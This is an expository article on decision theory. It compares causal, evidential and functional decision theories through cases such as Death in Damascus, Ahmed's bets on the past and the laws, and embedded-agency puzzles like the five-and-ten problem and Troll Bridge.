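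It follows that paying a fare to avoid death is a waste if the death is strongly inevitable. If it is only weakly inevitable, a person who can't tell which measure would work should still take the one most likely to, like the householder with enough sandbags for one door. But she learns nothing about the water by deciding to block the front door, whereas the man learns that he has chosen the wrong city whenever he settles on one. So CDT implies that some action would save him but never gives him a stable reason to take it. The coin also matters under FDT, because his death is no longer strongly inevitable if one of his options halves the chance of it.

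The first two rows seem more natural in ordinary English. Schwarz makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He allows for a backtracking reading when the predictor is very reliable, but advises defenders of FDT to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent *acted* differently, and to say openly that they are supposing something about the decision procedure. If he is right, "he would die whatever he did" is a misleading way to state FDT's view, which is that the agent would die whatever his procedure output.

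Levinstein and Soares give another example, in which CDT cannot fall back on a tie. The traveller can now go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay 1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000. Anyone who dies on Olympus talks with the gods, which is worth 1,501, so dying there is worth 500 after the fee.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
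| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than both cities in every column, so CDT rules it out however the traveller deliberates. But because Death will be wherever the traveller is, FDT compares only 0, 0 and 500 and recommends the climb, as does EDT. Levinstein and Soares think this is plainly the right answer. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can reply that, wherever Death has decided to go, the climber gets at least 1 less than in the worse city and perhaps 1,001 less than in the better one. People who accept that reasoning about the boxes have no new reason to reject it here.

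### How Death makes his predictions

FDT treats the book as varying with the man's choice only if the entry depends on his decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares illustrate this with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who bases her predictions on eye colour. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, her predictions about them are very accurate, but a blue-eyed person can't affect her prediction by deciding differently, even in FDT's sense, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a predictor who builds an accurate model of the chooser. If she sorts people into categories instead, FDT may recommend the same choice as CDT.

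The same question arises for Death. Suppose he has noticed that people who own camels run away, and writes "Aleppo" beside all their names. A camel owner who knew this could stay in Damascus and live, and should do so according to both CDT and FDT. This method would sometimes fail, so Death in the original story must use a better one. Levinstein and Soares say that if Death is reliable, his entry depends on the man's decision procedure whatever method Death uses. Their own eye-colour example suggests that this doesn't follow, because a predictor can have an excellent record with a group without responding to how any particular member decides.

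How Death chooses whom to warn may also matter. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on *Death in Damascus* points out that he can't simply warn everyone who is about to die, without considering how they would react. If a man would die in Damascus if not warned, but would flee safely to Aleppo if warned, the warning would be false. So a man's readiness to run can affect whether Death warns him at all, which is easy to overlook if we ask only what he should do after the warning.

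### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

If the man's procedure outputs "stay" in his situation, that is a mathematical fact, like the result of a sum. To apply FDT, he has to suppose that it outputs "go", which is impossible. On Lewis's account, "if my procedure output 'go', I would die" and "if my procedure output 'go', I would live" would both be automatically true, so he could learn nothing from either.

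Schwarz raises a similar objection. Mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it derive contradictions from it. If FDT's suppositions work like that, anything would follow from them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for determining what depends on the output of a procedure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates FDT as a version of CDT that chooses decision rules instead of acts and replaces physical causation with logical causation. It adds that this would require something like a formal theory of logical causation.

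Kocurek is a causal decision theorist, but he thinks FDT can survive this objection (*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*). "My procedure" can mean the particular function the man in fact uses, or *whichever* procedure he uses. He might have used a different one, so on the second reading "if my procedure output 'go'" describes something possible. The first reading matters only for an agent who is certain which function it uses and would remain certain under the supposition. Few people are like this, though an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be. Kocurek thinks that existing theories of impossible suppositions offer workable solutions even for such agents, and that it remains open which is best.

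I think this reply works for the man in Damascus, but it makes his disagreement with CDT easier to see. We are now supposing that he is a different sort of decision maker, which changes what Death wrote in the book only if he was already that sort of person when Death wrote it. A causal decision theorist will say that he can't choose tonight what sort of person he was then.

### Which theory does better

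Defenders of FDT often argue that people who follow it end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people we compare. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. According to FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz finds this insane. You are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it, and people in your position do far better if they pay. But people who would refuse are less likely to get into your position. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

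Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers make claims about how well decision theories perform without saying what it means to perform well. His example is Levinstein and Soares, who assert without a formal argument that CDT gets Death in Damascus wrong. He proposes asking how people would fare on average if everyone in a population had to follow a given theory, perhaps because of their education.

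We can apply this idea to travellers who learned their decision theory long before Death filled in his book. If they all follow FDT, they stay at home and average 0. If they all deliberate until the two cities tie and then go to Aleppo 49.5% of the time, they average −0.495, because Death still finds them all. The gap is about half a fare, but it grows to 49 if they can buy Ahmed's coin. A causal decision theorist can accept these averages and still deny that they settle what a traveller should do tonight, because Death has already written down one city and the traveller would be safe in the other.

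## Choosing when the past and the laws settle the choice

Death's book lists where people will be, and the man in Damascus cannot read his own entry. A determinist may think that the distant past and the laws of nature together form a similar record of everything she will do. This rarely matters to her decisions, because what she cares about does not usually depend on the record's contents. *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (Ahmed 2014) describes two bets in which it does.

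### Betting on the past

Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P on it, and Alice must choose between two bets on P. Before she chooses, he tells her what P is: the past caused her to take Bet 2. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

Suppose Alice is certain of determinism. Then she is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. Everyone in her position who takes Bet 1 loses 1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins 1. Under EDT, Bet 1 therefore has a value of −1 and Bet 2 has a value of 1.

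CDT uses the same credence in P for both bets, because nothing Alice does now affects the past. If that credence is p, then:

U(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1  
U(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is better by 9, whatever p is. Ahmed discusses the same case in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* and concludes that CDT is refuted, because following it means choosing a certain loss over a certain win.

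The trouble comes from the 10 in the top left of the table. Alice can win it only if P is true and she takes Bet 1, and the past and the laws rule out that combination. CDT still gives it a weight of p, because it evaluates Bet 1 by what would happen if she took it while the past stayed the same. It also counts against Bet 2 a loss of 10 that the laws rule out. Kment compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

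Some causal decision theorists accept the recommendation to take Bet 1. Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, points out that P is in effect a prediction that Alice will take Bet 2. It would be good news if this prediction had been made, but she can't control whether it was, and Bet 1 pays 9 more either way. He thinks this looks like Newcomb's problem and leans towards Bet 1.

Schwarz also thinks the wording of the story makes Bet 1 look worse than it is. If Alice had taken Bet 1, the past would not have caused her to take Bet 2, so P as Bob states it would have been false. P is then partly under her control, and even CDT recommends Bet 2. CDT also recommends Bet 2 if Bob decides who has won by watching which bet she takes, because the payoff then depends on her act and not on the past.

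Replacing "the laws" with "the laws of the actual world" causes a different problem. A bet that everything is just as it actually is seems impossible to lose. But if you had bet against it, something would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems you would have won. Schwarz attributes this problem to an ambiguity in "actually", and thinks the same ambiguity affects some versions of Ahmed's case.

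To avoid these problems, let L be a particular set of deterministic laws, and let P list the states of the world long ago that, together with L, lead to Bet 2. P is then as much a matter of the past as the contents of Newcomb's opaque box. CDT recommends Bet 1, but Alice still expects to lose if she takes it.

### Betting on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, Alice is confident, though not certain, that L is true. Someone asks her whether L is true, and she can raise her hand for "yes" or keep it down for "no". She cares only about answering correctly. It seems obvious that she should say "yes", and even Schwarz agrees that CDT faces a serious challenge here.

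If we evaluate counterfactuals in Lewis's way, CDT never prefers "yes":

1. Suppose that "yes" would be right if she said it. Then L would be true, so the past and L together lead to "yes".
2. If she said "no", the past would be the same. Since that past and L lead to "yes", L would have to be false.
3. So "no" would also be right if she said it.

Her credence that "no" would be right must therefore be at least as high as her credence that "yes" would be, however confident she is of L.

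Dorr's view of counterfactuals gives the intuitive answer to both bets. If Alice had said "no", L would still have been true and the past would have been slightly different. If she had taken Bet 1, P would have been false. But Kment constructs another bet to test this view. It is a bet on whether the laws and the state the world was *actually* in yesterday together settle that she will keep her hand down. A different past would not change which state was the actual one, so CDT again recommends the losing side. This bet depends on the word "actually", so Schwarz's complaint applies to it too.

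In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that the difficulty does not depend on a particular account of counterfactuals. He considers every theory that values an act by supposing that one performs it and averaging the values of the possible outcomes. These theories include EDT and the versions of CDT due to Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce.

He pairs the bet on the laws with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let R be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with L, leads to Alice's raising her hand. She gets a large prize if R is true and a small one if she keeps her hand down. By the reasoning that favours taking both boxes, she should keep it down, whatever the sizes of the prizes. Write "up" and "down" for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand or keeps it down. A theory that gives both of the verdicts a causal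 decision theorist wants must satisfy:

- up(L) > 1 − down(L), so that "yes" is the better answer about the laws;
- up(R) ≤ down(R), so that keeping her hand down is better however small the small prize is.

But if L is true and she raises her hand, R must be true, so up(L) ≤ up(R). If L is true and she keeps it down, R must be false, so down(R) ≤ 1 − down(L). Putting these together:

up(L) ≤ up(R) ≤ down(R) ≤ 1 − down(L)

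This contradicts the first requirement, so a causal decision theorist must either give up one of the two verdicts or stop valuing acts in this way. Elga, who is a causal decision theorist, admits that he wishes he did not have to choose.

### Leaving out what the laws exclude

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give up the dominance reasoning in cases like Alice's but keep it in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Their example is Simone, who is certain what the laws of nature are and 99% sure of a proposition H about the past. She can accept a bet on H, which wins her a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She has worked out that H and the laws together settle that she will not accept.

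Given her present credences, the expected value of accepting under CDT is 0.99(10,000) + 0.01(−10) = $9,899.90. But she knows that winning the car would violate the laws of nature, so if she accepts, H is false and she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson allow that "if I accepted, I would win a car" may be true, but deny that it gives her a reason to accept.

Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps:

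1. For each act a, strike out every dependency hypothesis K under which doing a would violate the laws.
2. Raise the credences in the remaining hypotheses in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. Call the results Crₐ(K).
3. Choose an act with the highest value of

S(a) = the sum, over the remaining hypotheses K, of Crₐ(K) × (utility of a under K)

For Simone, the calculation for accepting omits H, so S(accept) = −10 and S(refuse) = 0. In Alice's bet on the past, the calculation omits P for Bet 1 and not-P for Bet 2, so S(Bet 1) = −1 and S(Bet 2) = 1. In the usual Newcomb problem, the laws do not exclude a mistaken prediction, so the calculation omits nothing, and under the theory one should still take both boxes.

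The theory rules out combinations of an act and a hypothesis, and it rules out an act altogether only if every hypothesis excludes it. An ordinary determinist believes that some combinations are unlawful but doesn't know which, so she rules out none and follows CDT. The Londoner can therefore still compare going to the shelter with staying at the table. Sandgren and Williamson need not say that she is *able* to do each, since their theory is about which outcomes should count as reasons.

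It is unclear how sure a person must be before she strikes out a combination. Suppose Alice is only 99% sure that P would settle her choice. If the theory requires certainty, she should go back to Bet 1, although she will almost certainly lose. A lower threshold avoids this but looks arbitrary wherever we set it. Sandgren and Williamson also consider requiring knowledge instead of a level of confidence, but leave the question open.

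Kment objects with a bet that also involves a coin. Someone tossed it yesterday, out of Alice's sight, with a 60% chance of tails. Let P now be the proposition that the past and the laws settle that she will keep her hand down. If she raises her hand, she wins 1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins 1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so she knows that P will be false if she raises her hand and true if she doesn't. Her chance of winning is therefore 40% if she raises it and 60% if she keeps it down. But either act could win or lose without violating the laws, so Kment concludes that Selective CDT excludes nothing and, like CDT, recommends raising it. Dividing the possibilities more finely, by both P and the coin, would give the right answer, which is to keep it down, but Sandgren and Williamson's hypotheses specify only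 how outcomes depend on acts.

The theory was not meant to handle the bet on the laws by itself. One suggestion in Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) is to evaluate "no" at an impossible world where the past and the laws are the same and Alice says "no" anyway. L is true there, so "no" is wrong. Kment objects that this leaves two unrelated repairs for what looks like one problem.

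### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment's own theory starts from the facts that a person's decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. To evaluate an act, she assumes that these facts leave it possible, and asks how good an outcome she can then expect. Write ◇a for "the unaffected facts leave a possible" and D for "the unaffected facts settle whether I do a". Kment shows that the value of a is then

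H(a) = Cr(D | ◇a) × V(a | D) + Cr(not-D | ◇a) × U(a | not-D)

V is EDT's value and U is CDT's. If the facts settle whether she does a and leave a possible, she will do a. So under D, assuming that a is possible amounts to assuming that she does it, as in EDT. If the facts don't settle whether she does a, then a is possible anyway, so the assumption adds nothing and she can use CDT. When Alice is certain of determinism, only the evidential part remains, and the theory recommends Bet 2.

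The weight on V is her credence that the facts settle her choice, given that a is possible, which can differ from her credence in determinism. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the facts settle her choice between two acts and, if they do, equally likely that they settle it either way. Assuming that a is possible rules out the half of those cases in which they settle it against a, so the weight on V is 0.25/0.75 = ⅓. If her credence that they settle it is d instead of 50%, the weight is w = d/(2 − d).

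This has a striking consequence for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable whether or not the facts settle the choice, and that Alice thinks it 50% likely that the million is there if they don't. Then:

H(opaque box only) = 990,000w + 500,000(1 − w)  
H(both boxes) = 11,000w + 501,000(1 − w)

Taking only the opaque box is better if w is above 1/980, that is, if d is above about 1/490. Kment says only that such mixed cases depend on the details. But on these figures, someone who has even a 1% credence that the past and the laws settle her choice should take only the opaque box. This is a large concession for a causal decision theorist who adopts the theory to avoid losing Ahmed's bets.

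The recommendation can also change abruptly. If Alice is certain that the facts give one of her options a 99.99% chance but do not settle which one she takes, the theory recommends both boxes, by 501,000 to 500,000. If she becomes certain that they do settle it, the theory recommends one box, by 990,000 to 11,000. Kment replies that her credence that the million is there, given that taking one box is possible, jumps just as abruptly, from 50% to 99%.

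The theory usually favours "yes" in the bet on the laws, but not always. Suppose that Alice is certain that exactly one of these is true:

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and she will say "no" | 0.6 |
| L is true and she will say "yes" | 0.1 |
| L is false and nothing settles her answer | 0.3 |

She is 70% confident of L. But given the facts, "yes" is possible only in the last two rows, where the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4 = ¼. "No" is possible only in the first and last rows, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9 = ⅓. So she should say "no". Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Anyone who finds it obvious that people should affirm what they are confident of will probably disagree.

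Both repairs also conflict with Gibbard's dictum that we should compare acts using the same credences about the relevant facts. Like EDT, they evaluate Bet 1 as if P were certainly false and Bet 2 as if P were certainly true. Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory is a form of EDT, since it excludes P when evaluating Bet 1 because the laws rule out winning, not because taking the bet is bad news. Their reason differs from EDT's, but the theory still violates the dictum. Following the dictum would lead Alice back to Bet 1.

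### Whether there is anything to decide

Joyce defends CDT by denying that Alice faces a real decision if L is true. In a 2016 review that Sandgren and Williamson quote, he says that whatever she did, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. A person in a deterministic world can still face a real decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither settles what she will do. But if her payoffs force her to use possibilities that each leave only one act open, she is working out what she will do rather than deciding.

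If Alice gives some credence to L's being false, Joyce advises her to consider only that case. In that case, both bets are open to her, and Bet 1 is better. Kment replies with a choice between betting for and against determinism. The bet for it pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The bet against it loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. If we ignore the case in which determinism is true, we should bet against it to win $1, even if we are almost certain it is true.

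Sandgren and Williamson add a case in which the possibilities rule out some acts but never all except one:

| | P (excludes A) | Q (excludes B) | R (excludes C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two acts remain under each possibility, so even Joyce should agree that there is something to decide. CDT recommends A if P is likely enough, although nobody can win the 100 without violating the laws of nature. Under selective CDT, A has a value of 0 and the other acts have a value of 10. This seems the clearest case for excluding combinations rather than denying that there is a decision to make.

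Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT without denying that Alice has a choice. Elga assumes in his proof that she uses the same credences in both of his problems. Fusco replies that the prizes can change what a person expects to do, and therefore what she believes about predictions of her act. Suppose that a reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go there. The more confident you are that you will end up in a given town, the better that town looks. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor too. Alice may become confident that she will raise her hand when that wins the bet on L, and that she will keep it down in the Newcomb version, so that her credences in the two problems differ by the time she acts.

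This answers the proof as Elga states it, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to say "yes". On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the three-step argument that "no" is at least as good holds whatever her credences are, including those she ends up with. Fusco avoids committing herself on whether the past or the laws would have been different, so her defence is incomplete without another account of counterfactuals. She does explain how a determinist can have two options to evaluate. Even if one of them is impossible, Alice can make herself confident of either, and so can choose which one she believes is impossible. If she couldn't, Fusco would share Joyce's doubt that Alice was making a decision.

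In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara thinks it is a mistake to use one rule for counterfactuals in every context. On his view, we hold fixed the answers to the questions that matter in the context, provided that our acts don't affect those answers and that every answer leaves each act possible. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true. If we hold the answer fixed, Alice should say "yes". In the bet on the past, two natural questions give different results. If she asks only whether P is true, Bet 1 dominates. If she instead separates the case in which L is true from the cases in which it is false, Bet 1 loses 1 and Bet 2 wins 1 in the first case, which she is almost certain is actual. McNamara handles such conflicts by treating the counterfactuals as indeterminate. Elga had suggested exploring context-dependent theories, but warned that it may be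 hard to say what to hold fixed in a choice that combines both kinds of bet.

If determinism is true, we cannot instead hold fixed *everything* that our acts don't affect. Brian Hedden points out, in a passage McNamara quotes, that some of Lewis's dependency hypotheses would then be inconsistent with some of the acts, and those acts would have no defined value. Lewis's theory would therefore not rank Alice's options at all.

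Ahmed draws the evidentialist conclusion. He thinks we should picture a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, with different pasts as well as different futures, rather than as a fork in a single road. The differences in the past are usually microscopic and matter to nobody, but Alice has bet money on them. EDT can evaluate both of her options in this way without asking what would have happened if she had done something contrary to the laws of nature. However, by the same method, the woman with the termite letter should pay, and the householder, it seems, should leave her sandbags in the shed. Alice's losses are a reason to doubt CDT, but these two cases are still reasons to doubt EDT.

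The Londoner can decide whether to leave the table without resolving this dispute. Even if she is certain of determinism, her payoffs depend on the bombs, which don't settle her choice and aren't affected by it. Her choice also gives her no evidence about them. EDT, CDT and both repaired theories therefore all recommend going to the shelter.

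## Agents that can prove what they will do

The Londoner can compare going with staying because, whatever she thinks about determinism, she doesn't yet know which she will do. A computer program that can read its own code may be able to work out in advance what it will do. AI researchers have studied simple agents of this kind and found that such self-knowledge can lead them to reject their best option.

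### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all that matters to it is how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write both the agent and its surroundings, which they call the universe, as short programs that can refer to each other's code. Let A be the bill that the agent takes and U the amount that it receives. The universe pays what one would expect: if A = 10 then U = 10, and if A = 5 then U = 5. The agent works as follows:

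1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the 5.
3. Otherwise, take the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though it seems impossible to prove that taking the smaller bill pays more.

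The trouble starts with the word "if". The agent's sentences contain material conditionals, so if it takes the 5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true simply because its if-clause is false. Demski and Garrabrant call a conditional of this kind a spurious counterfactual, because the agent uses it as a guide to what would happen if it took the 10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a forerunner of FDT.)

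So far this shows only that the conditional is true *if* the agent takes the 5. To show that the agent does take it, we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so Peano arithmetic can express claims about what a program outputs and about what Peano arithmetic itself can prove. Write □P for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

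If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that if arithmetic proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves this sentence only when it can prove P anyway, although we might expect it to do so for every P, since we trust its proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If P is a contradiction, then □P → P amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent, so if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

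Now let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well. Therefore P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce them. It therefore proves □P → P.
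5. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
6. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Step 2 assumes that the agent has time to find the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for searches limited to proofs up to a certain length. The same reasoning works once that length is large enough, so thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

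Every step of the argument is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that it would get nothing by taking the 10, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5.

Löb's theorem can also lead to good results. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other. If "both cooperate" is provable, both copies will find proofs and cooperate, so the sentence will be true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and both cooperate. So a proof can help make its own conclusion true without causing a problem. The five-and-ten problem arises because the agent relies on a proof about an act it doesn't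 perform.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the 5 if its search succeeds and the 10 only by default. A fairer agent would accept any proof of what the two bills pay and take the bill shown to pay more. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the 10, because the universe's code is so simple that the direct proof is very short. But if we replaced the universe with a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, the direct proof would get longer, while the spurious one would hardly grow because it can bypass the complicated part.

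Someone else could also exploit the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give it a proof that is valid but spurious, so checking doesn't protect the agent.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies an agent that knows the order of its own search. For each bill, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which it can prove "if I take this bill, I get this payoff". It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether any given sentence is provable, so its search always ends. If the agent can prove that it won't take a bill, every conditional about taking that bill is provable, and it records whichever payoff it tested first.

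Let f₅ and f₁₀ be the payoffs that it tests first for the two bills, and suppose that it takes the 10 if the recorded payoffs are equal. It follows from Benson-Tilsen's general result that the agent takes the 5 if and only if

f₁₀ < 5 and f₁₀ < f₅.

For example, the agent takes the 5 if it starts by looking for proofs that the smaller bill pays 5 and the larger pays 0. If it starts with a payoff of 10 for both, it takes the 10. In that case, a proof that it wouldn't take the 10 would make it record a payoff of 10 for that bill and take it. A system that proves only truths therefore can't contain such a proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting with the highest possible payoff for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the acts pay.

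Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a rule that has the same effect. Before the agent compares its options, it searches, for each option, for a proof that it won't take that option. If it finds one, it takes that option immediately. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the option would make the proved sentence false. It therefore can't reject an option on the basis of a conditional that is true only because its if-clause is provably false. Researchers call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

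An obvious drawback of the rule is that the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule.

The rule also protects only agents that follow it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply a proof-based method to a program that always outputs "Low", and ask which of "Low", "Medium" and "High" would have been best for it. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", it gets the best possible payoff. The method may therefore choose "Medium" even though "High" pays more. The rule lets an agent avoid asking what would happen if it did something that it provably won't do, but we still can't answer that question.

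### Acts of probability zero

An agent that follows EDT uses conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals. But suppose it is certain that it will take the 5. Then:

Cr(U = 10 | A = 10) = Cr(U = 10 and A = 10) / Cr(A = 10) = 0/0

This is undefined, so EDT cannot assign a value to taking the 10. The problem is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and everything else that affects the output, so an ideal Bayesian agent that knows all of this about itself is certain what it will do.

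Real machines can malfunction, so an agent might reasonably give a small probability to every act. The value of each act is then defined, but it may be badly wrong. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take its best option only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. Suppose that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, that the agent goes right only if it is damaged, and that the damage costs it 100. Then:

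V(left) = 5  
V(right) = 10 − 100 = −90

So the agent goes left, perhaps only because of this calculation, although going right wouldn't damage its circuits. An onlooker who saw the agent go right should expect the −90, just as someone who sees a householder laying sandbags should expect a severe flood.

Another remedy is to make the agent choose at random now and then. If it faces many similar choices and sometimes takes the 10, it will learn that the 10 is worth more. This works only if it can't predict when it is about to choose at random. Otherwise it may treat its random choices as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary ones. One way to prevent this is to make it do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

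Demski and Garrabrant point out that an experiment shows only what happens when the agent acts *unpredictably*. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that the agent would commit only as a rare, random experiment, so stealing could turn out well whenever the agent tried it. But the interviewer would refuse to hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy, because the policy would be visible in its code. Experiments also require repeated choices, and someone deciding whether to stay at the table during an air raid can't repeat the choice.

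### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, a problem due to Sam Eisenstat, the rule of doing what one has ruled out leads an agent to make a mistake. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

This agent assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove. If it assigns an act probability 0, it performs that act immediately. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, and wades if there is a tie. The troll counts the agent's reason for crossing as bad only if the agent crossed because it had assigned crossing probability 0. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

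1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so crossing can't have looked better to it than the stream.
3. It must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. This shows that if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.
5. So the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up, and it wades through the stream.

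The agent would still wade if the loss from the explosion were tiny, even a millionth of a unit. Yet the troll would have left the bridge alone if the agent had crossed because crossing looked better. Crossing at random as an experiment doesn't help if the troll counts that as a bad reason too. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it found the proof.

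An agent that acts only on proofs is easier to defend when it refuses to cross a bridge that is safe only if arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But an agent that uses probabilities should be able to accept a small risk, and the one here is instead certain that crossing would end in disaster.

An onlooker who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. The agent's mistake is to use the onlooker's reasoning to decide what to do. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw a winning queen sacrifice but rejected it because players who give up their queens are usually weak and would bungle the moves that follow.

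### Taking the consequences as given

Another approach is to build the consequences of each act into the agent's model of the world, instead of deriving them from proofs or conditional probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein describe a diagram with one point for the output of the agent's algorithm and arrows from it to everything that depends on it. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the output to that option and follows the arrows. The conditionals of FDT are supposed to work like this. In the five-and-ten problem, an arrow runs from the output to the payment, so setting the output to 10 gives a payment of 10, whichever bill the agent actually takes.

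This gives the right answer because whoever drew the diagram already knew how the payment depends on the agent. FDT still lacks a general method, which would have to start from a detailed physical description of the world and recognize copies of the algorithm, even those written in another programming language. It would also have to cover an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time, and people who predict the agent using a rough model of it. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed. They were unsure whether it makes sense to ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic program output something that it doesn't.

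Five years later, Demski and Garrabrant still found it unclear what makes one of these counterfactuals correct. The right answer seems obvious to us because we look at the problem from outside. We have described the payment as a function of what the agent does, and we can imagine putting a different agent in its place. The agent can't observe that function. Demski and Garrabrant consider whether there are any correct counterfactuals, or whether we only seem to find them because of how we set up the problem. But they think that calling counterfactuals subjective would leave unexplained how people manage to take the $10.

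A woman who knows that she will take the $10 can still ask what would happen if she took the $5. Her answer may be absurd, for instance that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she still concludes that taking the $5 would be worse. The agent, however, reaches an absurd conclusion about the better option, and so never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant use this mistake to show that we don't fully understand how anyone works out the consequences of an act, even in a case as simple as choosing the larger of two bills. They are not predicting that future machines will make it.

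### Agents that predict themselves

Several more recent papers study agents that use probabilities to predict their own acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain that Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle to showing that agents who must prove things about their actions will keep their properties over time. The obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches some positive results for them. But such agents still need probabilities for what would follow from acts they don't expect to perform.

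In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and treats itself as standing outside its environment. They study a version that predicts its acts and observations together, as a single sequence, and prove that it can fail to learn even an environment that simply repeats each act back to it. This failure requires an adversary to choose the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such acts itself. Rescaling its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

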